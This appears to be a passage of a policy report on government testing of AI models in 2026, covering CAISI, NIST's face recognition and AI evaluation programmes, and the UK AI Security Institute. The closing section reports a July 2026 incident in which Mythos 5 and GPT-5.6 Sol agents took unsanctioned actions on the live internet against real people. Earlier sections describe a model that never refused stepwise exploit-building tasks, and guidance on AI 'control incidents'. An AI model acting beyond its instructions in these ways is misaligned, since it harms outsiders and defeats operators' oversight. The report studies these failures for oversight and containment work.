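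CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model matched American models only two months old. Both results can be accurate, since CAISI got the same score as DeepSeek on the test it repeated. DeepSeek had chosen benchmarks on which its model did well, and it did worse on several that DeepSeek left out, including PortBench.

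A sceptic could make the same complaint about CAISI, which is supposed to promote American dominance and could pick tests that favour American models. The center says it chose its benchmarks in advance, and it published its method, but outsiders cannot repeat PortBench. CAISI also reported a result that an agency that only wanted to discourage buyers from using DeepSeek would have left out. On five of seven benchmarks, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model that CAISI thought most comparable.

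### What the GLM-5.2 report adds

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished testing it on 8 July. The full report, NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), describes the model as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and about as well on cyber tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. The table gives some of the success rates, in per cent.

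| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on browser software) | 21.4 | no result | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (capture the flag) | 39.3 | 32 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (items not public) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

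All four models score above 90% on the science and mathematics questions, so those tests barely distinguish them. The cyber tests and PortBench show much larger gaps. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but the model did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that CAISI wrote itself.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests. But it never refused, in up to 300 messages, on ten tasks that required it to build a working exploit step by step and stated no bad intent. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Z.ai had published no results of its own on safeguards or cyber ability, so the government had no industry tests of either to rely on. CAISI notes that anyone who runs the model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

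Even here, CAISI had some help from the developer. It used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores fell by 5–10% without it. Z.ai had published the prompt, so CAISI did not have to ask for it.

### Whether open weights explain what became public

CAISI's recent reports cover only open-weight models, which it can test without anyone's permission. Some evidence suggests that this is not why the reports are limited to those models. The two joint tests of 2024 covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both closed models whose developers had voluntary agreements with the center, so such agreements can evidently lead to publication.

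The GLM-5.2 report also includes results for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had made available only to selected partners. CAISI tested it with its system-level safeguards switched off, which it could hardly have done without Anthropic's help, and NIST published the model's success rate at building exploits. A government can therefore publish a measurement of a dangerous ability without publishing the attack itself. But CAISI included these results only for comparison with the Chinese model and drew no conclusions about the risks of Mythos Preview.

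OpenAI's gpt-oss is a useful case because it is both American and open-weight. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives gpt-oss's scores on eight benchmarks, again as a comparison. CAISI could have written a separate report on gpt-oss without asking OpenAI, but it does not seem to have done so. It may have thought the model too weak to justify one.

The center's mandate explains the pattern better than permission does. Its listed tasks include assessing the systems of "adversaries" and measuring how widely people adopt them. The Kimi report therefore includes download figures and a test of how often the model repeats Chinese Communist Party talking points (about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English). Open weights made these tests possible, but the reports also showed American models in the lead, so the administration had little reason to withhold the reports.

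### The spring and summer of 2026

Within weeks of the May agreements, White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of them while the administration finished an executive order on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story. The removal did not necessarily end the agreements, and nobody seems to have reported that it did.

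Just before the May agreements became public, the administration was reportedly considering a mandatory review of models before release. Trump called off a first signing of his AI order, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation. The order he signed in June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, kept participation voluntary. Much of it concerns cybersecurity, including a joint effort with industry to find and patch software flaws.

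That month, Trump also issued a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). He addressed it to fifteen officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of personnel management, but not to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department contains CAISI.

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Journal's sources said that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of models while the administration put the order into effect. The center went on testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Trump's adviser David Sacks worried that overzealous testing by anyone could slow the release of models.

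OpenAI defended CAISI, discussing its importance with administration officials and publicly calling for it to get more money and responsibility. This suggests that CAISI's technical work is good, since a company gains little from a tester that wastes its time. But OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, because security agencies might be more willing than CAISI to delay a release. Its support is therefore weak evidence that CAISI is independent of the companies.

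In mid-June the government barred non-citizens from accessing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, was reportedly briefed on the abilities of the model his staff had tested, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But Transformer found that the pressure on the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. The center also had only a marginal part in the decision to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

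The government can take drastic action on a model while its own test results stay secret and have little visible effect. CAISI's findings may have supported the restriction on Anthropic or shown it to be excessive. Because they are unpublished, outsiders cannot judge whether the government acted on evidence.

NIST then published the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, during the reported halt. The release note, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), gives no reason for the exception. The White House may have exempted Chinese models, or approved this one report. Either would fit an administration that wanted to control what NIST published more than to stop all publication.

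### A testing framework that stayed confidential

Trump had asked officials in June to design a voluntary testing framework by 1 August, and they finished on time. Developers would give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Thirty days is enough for a deep round of testing as UK AISI describes it, but the access period could be much shorter.

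Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the tests measure how well a model can hack. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. The official who confirmed the tests did not immediately say what the government would measure or how it would report the results.

Developers had not seen the details either when the White House invited them to a briefing on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* adds that people familiar with the plans expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. If so, the framework may have changed who oversees the tests more than the tests themselves. Transformer had reported that CAISI would play a "crucial" role, but the administration has not explained what that role would involve.

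The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say which companies took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but the public did not learn the result.

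There is a case for some of this secrecy. Test items have to stay secret, and a detailed account of a successful attack might help criminals. Companies may also be more willing to share unreleased models if the results stay private. But these reasons do not require the government to hide the list of participants, the general standards or a summary score. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House to release the framework, arguing that people have a right to know how the government interprets the law.

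### What stopped and what continued

In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. NIST still publishes guidance on testing and securing AI systems, so the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026) is too broad in saying that the center "has stopped publishing its research".

| Activity | What happened |
|---|---|
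| Testing American models before release | Continued, though mostly out of sight |
| Separate reports on American models | None since the two joint tests of 2024, as far as NIST's pages show |
| Reports on Chinese models | GLM-5.2 on 17 July 2026, with nothing newer on the center's page by 24 November |
| Guidance on methods and security | Continued, with new documents in October and November |

CAISI had therefore gone about a year and a half without a separate report on an American model before the June order to stop. The order mainly affected reports on Chinese models, though it also ended any prospect of new reports on American models soon. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 did become public in 2026, but through UK AISI. Officials reportedly gave the unfinished testing framework as the reason for the halt, which continued at least in part after they had finished the framework by August.

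On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that get out of control during training or testing. The National Law Review summarises them. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. If an outsider tricks the agent with a planted prompt, the action counts as instructed, so it does not meet the definition.

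Much of the advice is concrete. Developers should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the systems that contain them. After an incident, they should keep the model's weights and tamper-resistant logs. They should also have people check the key facts and use models from a different family as a cross-check. Before restarting, they should replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it.

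The agencies also ask companies to report incidents and near-misses to CAISI and the NSA. This reporting is voluntary except where existing law requires it. But the National Law Review expects the definitions to shape contracts, insurance and lawsuits, where a company that ignored the practices could have trouble showing that it took reasonable care.

On 24 November, CAISI released a draft on another subject, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and it is taking comments until 22 February. "Uplift" is how much an AI system improves what people can do. It is often a better measure of the danger than the score of a model tested alone, because a model may know a great deal about biology and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory.

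Neither document gives a company's test results. NIST still advises developers and other testers on how to test models, but the public no longer learns what CAISI finds in its own tests. Good guidance can improve many tests that CAISI lacks the staff to run, but a bank or a hospital cannot learn from guidance alone whether a particular model is dangerous.

### Reporting to the White House

The White House drew closer to the center in the autumn. On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI, and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and the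 Pentagon's chief technology officer to the list, and says the group answers to Trump and Wiles.

The Force had started work by 16 October, with 120 days to produce its report (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If the count began that day, the report is due in mid-February 2027. The Force also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On the same day, NIST and its partners published their voluntary practices for reporting incidents.

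Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. They asked for anonymity to protect current staff. Their account fits the earlier report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, though the two reports may describe the same change at different stages. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

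Critics of the arrangement fear that political staff could change or play down findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice warns that treating model safety as a national security issue gives officials grounds for secrecy and draws attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. An informal arrangement makes this worse, because Congress has more trouble overseeing an unwritten chain of command.

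The events of the spring and summer support these critics, but they also show that the center already had little independence. While CAISI still answered to the Commerce Department, White House officials removed the center's director in April, had its announcement taken down in May and stopped its reports in June.

Others think that being close to the president could bring the center prominence and perhaps money. The decision on Anthropic's models is their best evidence. Britain's experience supports their view too. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer judges that the institute has more influence across government than CAISI does, yet UK AISI continues to publish.

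A testing body can be close to political leaders without being silenced, but the American center, CAISI, has so far been silent without clearly gaining influence or funds. Both sides could still be right if officials take CAISI's results more seriously in private while the public sees none of them. CAISI would then be a better adviser but a poorer check on what companies and the government say about AI.

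### Dependence on developers and on political leaders

The five questions show that CAISI depends on different people at different stages of a test.

| Question | American model before release | Chinese open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the test? | CAISI, with a White House framework for hacking tests since August 2026 | CAISI |
| Who runs it? | CAISI, sometimes with other agencies | CAISI |
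| Who pays? | Congress | Congress |
| Who controls access? | The developer | Nobody, once the weights are public |
| Who decides what is published? | The administration, and possibly the developer under its agreement | The administration |

The balance of power shifts from developers, who control access at the beginning, to political leaders, whose permission CAISI needs to release a result. Political leaders also choose the center's director, request its budget and can change its tasks.

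These two forms of dependence can conflict. In June OpenAI was trying to preserve CAISI's role while officials were restricting it. An administration hostile to one company could also publish bad results about it and withhold similar results about a rival. The White House's dispute with Anthropic makes this a practical concern, although there is no evidence that the White House has used CAISI's findings in this way.

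Private testers alone do not solve the problem. Developers agreed in their September accord with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role that leaves for government testing. CAISI could check the auditors' work, but only if developers gave it the same access as the auditors and the administration let it publish any disagreement.

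If Congress required developers to submit their models, CAISI would no longer depend on their goodwill, but the White House could still keep the results secret. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House, would write the center's tasks into law. According to Transformer, the bill would in effect let CAISI continue its current work, which for closed American models means testing what developers agree to give it.

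## NIST's face recognition tests and its 2026 AI evaluation platform

Companies that enter NIST's face recognition tests give up the control over testing that frontier AI developers keep. They send their software to NIST, which runs it on its own computers against photographs the companies have never seen and publishes the results by company name. NIST has run such tests for more than 20 years, according to the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. In July 2026, it launched a similar programme for AI models.

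### How the face tests work

Face recognition software converts a photo of a face into a list of numbers, called a template, and compares two templates to get a similarity score. It reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. One-to-one verification compares a face with a single photo, such as a traveller's face with her passport photo. One-to-many identification searches a database for anyone who looks like the person in a photo.

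Any organisation in the world can enter NIST's face recognition test free of charge, as Grother and Ngan explain in *Still Face 1:1 Verification Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* (2017). It must first sign NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), which rules out anonymous entries. A developer can withdraw without a public record only until NIST receives its software. After that, NIST publishes all the results, good or bad.

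The developer sends NIST an encrypted, compiled program, which NIST can run without seeing the source code. NIST agrees to protect the program as a business secret and use it only for the agreed test.

According to *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST next runs the program on a few sample images to confirm that it gives the same outputs as on the developer's machines. NIST then times the program, runs the full test and publishes a report. If the program is too slow or crashes, NIST sends the developer the details, asks for a new version and posts no accuracy results.

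The test photographs come from government files, such as visa applications and police mugshots, so NIST does not have to pay specialists to write test items. To keep developers from learning the photographs, NIST bars their software from contacting any server or writing to any outside file, and it can stop all of a developer's tests if it catches a program doing so. It also limits developers to one submission every four months, partly because someone who got a new score every day could gradually tune a program to photographs they had never seen.

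A script generates the results, including rankings in which few companies look good. In January 2026 Entrust's algorithm ranked 178th in a comparison of visa and border photos, up from 289th for its predecessor, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*. Companies accept being ranked publicly because their customers expect a NIST evaluation. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* says many public and private contracts treat one as a minimum, and some explicitly require it.

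The main weakness of the tests is that developers do not have to submit the software they sell. A company can send NIST a slow, accurate prototype that runs within the time limits and sell its customers something else.

### The 2019 study of demographic differences

In December 2019 NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study of whether face recognition software worked equally well for different groups of people. NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI supplied the photographs, along with each person's age, sex, and race or country of birth.

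The researchers measured false positives, which are matches between photos of two different people, and false negatives, which are failures to match two photos of the same person. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On the good-quality photos from immigration applications, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. They were also more common for women than for men. Several Chinese algorithms had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. The researchers did not investigate causes, but NIST quoted Grother as calling the results for Asian algorithms an encouraging sign that more diverse training data might help.

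Most earlier academic studies had missed the larger of these differences. They compared false negatives at a fixed false positive rate, but real systems use the same threshold for everyone. Grother and colleagues therefore kept each algorithm's threshold fixed and reported both error rates for each group.

People drew opposite conclusions from the study. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher on bias in AI, called it a "comprehensive rebuttal" of vendors who said bias did not exist or had gone away, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, pointed out in *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) that some highly accurate algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups in one-to-many searches. Both are right about the data, since most of the algorithms treated groups differently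 and some of the best hardly did. A police force therefore needs to know how the algorithm it is buying performs. NIST helps by publishing results for each named algorithm, although Grother and colleagues recommend that owners also test their own system on their own images.

### What the study changed, and the programme in 2026

NIST later began publishing demographic results for each algorithm as a regular part of the programme. *FRTE Demographics* sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match overall. It then gives the false match rates for the best and worst groups and the ratio between them.

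A false match rate of 3 in 100,000 sounds negligible, and for unlocking a phone it may be. But suppose a program searches a database by making *N* separate comparisons, each with a probability *p* of a false match. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With *p* = 0.00003 and 10,000 people of the same sex, age group and region as the person in the photo, the probability of at least one false match is about 26%. For a group with a rate ten times higher, it is about 95%. An operator with a large database would choose a stricter threshold, and some programs search in other ways, so NIST also measures errors in one-to-many searches directly.

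NIST has since renamed the programme the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation and moved tasks such as age estimation into a separate programme. It paused testing from early August to 8 September 2025 to update its computers, according to Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests*. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes new companies still entering in 2026, including Iris ID and a Vietnamese telecoms firm. NIST dates its summary table of demographic differences to March 2025, so the table may leave out the newest algorithms.

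In August 2026 the French company Idemia announced that it had come first in most of NIST's one-to-many tests, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026). So NIST was still releasing face recognition results two months after officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Face recognition was less politically sensitive that summer, but NIST's publication rules probably also help keep results public. NIST promises in advance to publish every result, so a developer would notice if its result were withheld and could complain.

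### The AI Technology Evaluation

On 27 July 2026 NIST announced its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which applies much of the same method to AI models. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs it, rather than CAISI. In the first three tests, described in NIST's *AITE Overview*, a model receives an image with a question and must answer in text.

| Test | What it is for | Trials | Scoring |
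|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | A basic skill in tuning tiny devices that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Human genome | Checking genetic variants for reference datasets | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety | Recognising emergencies in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function, which weights misses and false alarms |

NIST uses test data from outside organizations as well as its own. A hospital or laboratory, for example, can offer an original dataset that nobody else can access and a matching task, and NIST will measure how well leading models do the task. Developers can submit models to see how they compare with others. Anyone who accepts the rules can do either, and NIST's *FAQs* say it protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a government category for material that is sensitive but not secret. A company that supplied a dataset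 and also entered a model would know the answers to its own test, so NIST has to guard against that.

NIST (2026) plans to expand the programme in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tests. It will publish a leaderboard with each model's name, scores and statistical uncertainty. NIST says in its overview that it posts results for all submitted systems, but in its road map it promises them only for "each eligible model". NIST should settle which rule applies before a well-known company gets a bad score.

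AITE started with results from one model, an open-source model from autumn 2025 that the overview lists only as "Example Model 1". NIST planned to begin evaluations in August, but the overview lists no company's model. NIST warns that scores on so few tasks don't predict how a model will do on others. None of the three tests measures a dangerous ability, so a government could not use even a full leaderboard to judge whether a model could help an attacker.

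The five questions have similar answers for the two programmes:

| Question | Face recognition tests | AITE |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the test? | NIST | NIST, partly from tasks that data providers offer |
| Who runs it? | NIST | NIST |
| Who pays? | The government; entry is free | The government, as far as the rules show |
| Who controls access? | The developer, until it submits | The developer, until it submits |
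| Who decides what is published? | NIST, under rules set in advance | NIST, under rules set in advance |

### Why frontier models are harder to test this way

Companies with closed frontier models do not normally hand over the weights, which are a model's trained parameters. Anyone who stole them could run the model without paying for it and remove its safeguards. NIST would also need much larger computers to run these models. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, while each of NIST's face-testing machines had 24 gigabytes of graphics memory in total in 2017.

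If the developer of an AI model keeps the weights, the tester normally has to send its questions to the developer's servers. In face recognition, by contrast, NIST would stop testing a company whose software sent data to a server. CAISI has not published the items in its programming test, PortBench, but it presumably had to send them to OpenAI to test GPT-5.5. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions or train on them, but the tester cannot easily check compliance. A leak also does more damage to a test with a few dozen expert-written tasks than to one with millions of photographs.

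The tasks are different too. Government records show whether two photographs belong to the same person, so a computer can score millions of comparisons. NIST also requires face software to give the same output every time for the same input, and doesn't let developers supply settings that NIST would have to adjust. These rules make the test fair and cheap to run, but they leave no room for elicitation and wouldn't work for evaluating an AI agent, which has to remember what it has done, use tools and try different approaches.

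NIST seems to accept that standard tests are not enough. In August 2026 it released a draft method, the TEVV-Athlon Framework, to help organisations build evaluations for their own purposes, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). These tests may be more relevant, but their results will be harder to compare across organisations than scores on a shared leaderboard.

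Test results are also harder to publish for AI models than for face recognition algorithms. NIST can rank face algorithms without helping criminals much, but if it publicly ranked AI models by how much they help with biological weapons, an attacker could use the ranking to choose a model. NIST could withhold such scores or publish them in broad bands, although it has already published Claude Mythos Preview's success rate at building exploits.

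Even if NIST solved all these problems, frontier developers would have less reason to take part than face recognition companies do, because frontier developers already sell their models to millions of people without a NIST score. Federal agencies could change this by requiring a score before they buy a model.

### Testing without exchanging secrets

On 27 March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for working with other people's confidential data. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the two organisations will study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the test has to stay private. NIST wants to use the results in voluntary standards and guidance.

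OpenMined's main software is PySyft. OpenMined's *PySyft featured in UK DSIT Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques* explains that a company uses it to load information about its system onto a secure server. Outside researchers then send queries and get answers without seeing the underlying data, which protects the company. OpenMined has also combined PySyft with a secure enclave to protect the tester's questions. A secure enclave is a part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

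In a typical scheme, the tester and the developer first agree on an evaluation program and on what it may output. The enclave loads the program, and the processor signs a record of what was loaded, which both sides check. The developer then sends its model and the tester sends its questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can decrypt them. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed output, so the developer never sees the questions and the tester never gets the weights.

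OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes how OpenMined tried this in a small pilot with Anthropic and staff from UK AISI. UK AISI hosted a set of biology questions, and the enclave ran on an NVIDIA H100, a processor widely used for AI. The pilot showed that the parts could work together. Because Anthropic supplied an open-source model as a stand-in for its own, the pilot did not show that a developer would trust an enclave with its most valuable model.

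OpenMined has also announced a test of a real commercial model, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. "Double-blind" presumably means that neither side saw the other's secrets. The test is better evidence than the pilot, although it comes from the organisation that makes the software. NIST does not seem to have published any results from its own agreement with OpenMined yet.

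Enclaves could prevent stolen weights and leaked questions if both sides trust the company that makes the processor. They are less helpful for open-ended tasks. An agent that needs the internet has to connect to systems outside the enclave, and each connection could leak information. If the agreed output is only a score, the tester can't read the transcripts. The two sides could agree to release them, but a developer may not want to share its model's raw chain of thought.

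A developer can still refuse to take part, or submit a weaker version than the one it plans to sell. Enclaves could in principle handle the second problem better than the face tests do. The signed record can include a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. If the developer also served customers from enclaves, a tester could compare the two fingerprints to confirm that it had tested the model on sale.

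## The UK AI Security Institute

NIST both develops measurement methods and tests models. The UK split these jobs when it set up UK AISI in 2023. Civil servants at the institute test frontier models, while two older organisations, the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), work on standards and measurement.

### Why the government tests models itself

BSI publishes Britain's written standards but is not part of the government. Its committees include people from companies, universities and consumer groups, who have to agree on each text. BSI also represents the UK on the international committee that writes AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage the AI it builds or uses. A company can follow that standard without letting an outsider test its models.

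NPL is a government-owned laboratory that maintains the UK's reference measurements, such as those for time and mass. It also researches ways to measure how reliable an AI system's output is. BSI, NPL and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, run the AI Standards Hub, which helps companies find AI standards and take part in writing them.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* explains why ministers wanted their own testing body. Developers did their own safety research, but there was no common standard of quality. Testing for national security risks required very sensitive knowledge that only governments could use. Ministers also thought they could not write good rules for a technology they did not understand, and they wanted a publicly accountable body to carry out evaluations.

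BSI would have been poorly suited to this work. The security services could hardly share secrets with a committee that includes developers, and the committee might take years to agree on tests that new models make obsolete in months. But under the British arrangement, UK AISI's methods don't automatically become standards that a buyer could write into a contract. In the US, CAISI at least belongs to the agency that helps industry write standards.

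The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in April 2026 that UK AISI's role was to build an evidence base for government decisions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government wants existing regulators to deal with most AI systems at the point of use.

The institute's remit narrowed in February 2025, when the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said its scientists would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and would not look into freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office, according to the science department (DSIT) in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. DSIT housed the institute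 until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved it to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*.

### Funding, staff and pay

In 2023, the government provided an initial £100 million for the task force that became the institute. DSIT later allocated the institute £66 million for the year to March 2026 and £60 million for each of the following four years. Its annual funding was therefore set to fall by 9% and then stay flat, while inflation reduced what the money would buy.

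The autumn 2026 Budget added £120 million to the institute's funding, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. techUK does not say what period the money covers. If the government spread it over the three years from April 2027, the institute would have £100 million a year in total.

Two published comparisons with CAISI seem to conflict. In July 2026 Transformer put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. In November, Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The two outlets appear to have used different years for Britain and different definitions for the US. At an exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound, the possible ratios are as follows:

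| UK AISI's budget | CAISI at $15 million (with half of its loan) | CAISI at $10 million (appropriation only) |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million (2025/26) | 5.9 | 8.9 |
| £60 million (2026/27) | 5.4 | 8.1 |

Transformer's figure matches the top left of the table and the Associated Press figure matches the bottom right, so both are sound. The Associated Press figure is more current because CAISI's loan period has ended, but it leaves out the extra £120 million, which could raise the ratio to about 13. If Congress granted the $27 million that the Trump administration requested and Britain spent only £60 million, the ratio would fall to 3.

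Transformer also reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. By IFP's estimate of what a specialist costs, CAISI's $15 million would have paid for about 43 people, which would give UK AISI at least 130. UK AISI had six times as much money as CAISI, so it could spend up to twice as much per person. Some of the difference probably pays for computing, contractors and grants to outside researchers.

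The British government also promised the institute priority access to the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers. The supercomputers are useful for studying open-weight models and developing safeguards, but don't help much with closed models.

UK AISI pays more than is normal for the civil service. Its job advertisements have offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, and about half of the top package is an allowance added to a civil service salary. But £145,000 is about $196,000, almost exactly the salary IFP assumes for a CAISI specialist. Britain has therefore built a much larger team without offering more than the top of the main American government pay scale, although that salary is more attractive to job-seekers in London if rival employers there pay less than those in Washington.

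Several of the institute's leaders came from the companies it tests. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, worked at OpenAI. The government also recruits from its security services. According to Transformer, in September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, as the institute's interim director.

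### What the institute has found

A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that UK AISI was one of a handful of organisations that could test Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In one of the institute's hardest cyber tests, a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated network without human help. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10 in May.

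Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better. If the two versions were equally capable, chance would produce a gap this large roughly three times in ten. But an attacker doesn't have to succeed every time, and a model that finishes 30% of its attempts has an 83% chance of finishing at least one of five, if the attempts are independent. The April result was therefore serious enough to justify restricting the model, regardless of whether the newer version was better.

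Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, but there is no public evidence that UK AISI's test was the reason. Other findings by the institute clearly reached the developers, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's own safety documentation listed vulnerabilities that the institute had found. A developer that lists a vulnerability has probably also tried to fix it, which would improve the product even if it did not delay the release.

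UK AISI also tests models without anyone's permission. It reports on its website that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI independently put GLM-5.2 about four months behind on cyber tasks. The two governments used different test sets and reached similar results, which makes it less likely that either chose its tests to flatter American models.

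### The incident of July 2026

UK AISI's testing has also put outsiders at risk. In July 2026 the institute tested seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges (simulated networks for hacking exercises) to compare a new range with an existing one. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. UK AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. The institute's *Incident Report* describes such settings as common practice among evaluators who want to measure a model's full ability.

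In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included such actions, compared with one of Sol's 35 (3%). UK AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on the vigilance of people outside the institute.

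The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. Three days later, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the agents while they worked. It had also given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from their isolated test environment to get online.

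The instructions were partly to blame. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds, but it did not explain how they could use the internet. Some prompts also contained errors that made the task look impossible by legitimate means. UK AISI does not think the instructions fully explain what happened, since agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed.

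The institute drew several lessons:

- Staff should have to justify internet access for each evaluation, and technical controls should limit where an agent can connect.
- Monitoring should follow a run as it happens and be able to block actions outside its scope.
- Before a run, someone should check that the agent can solve the task in the intended way.
- Evaluators should design containment on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions.

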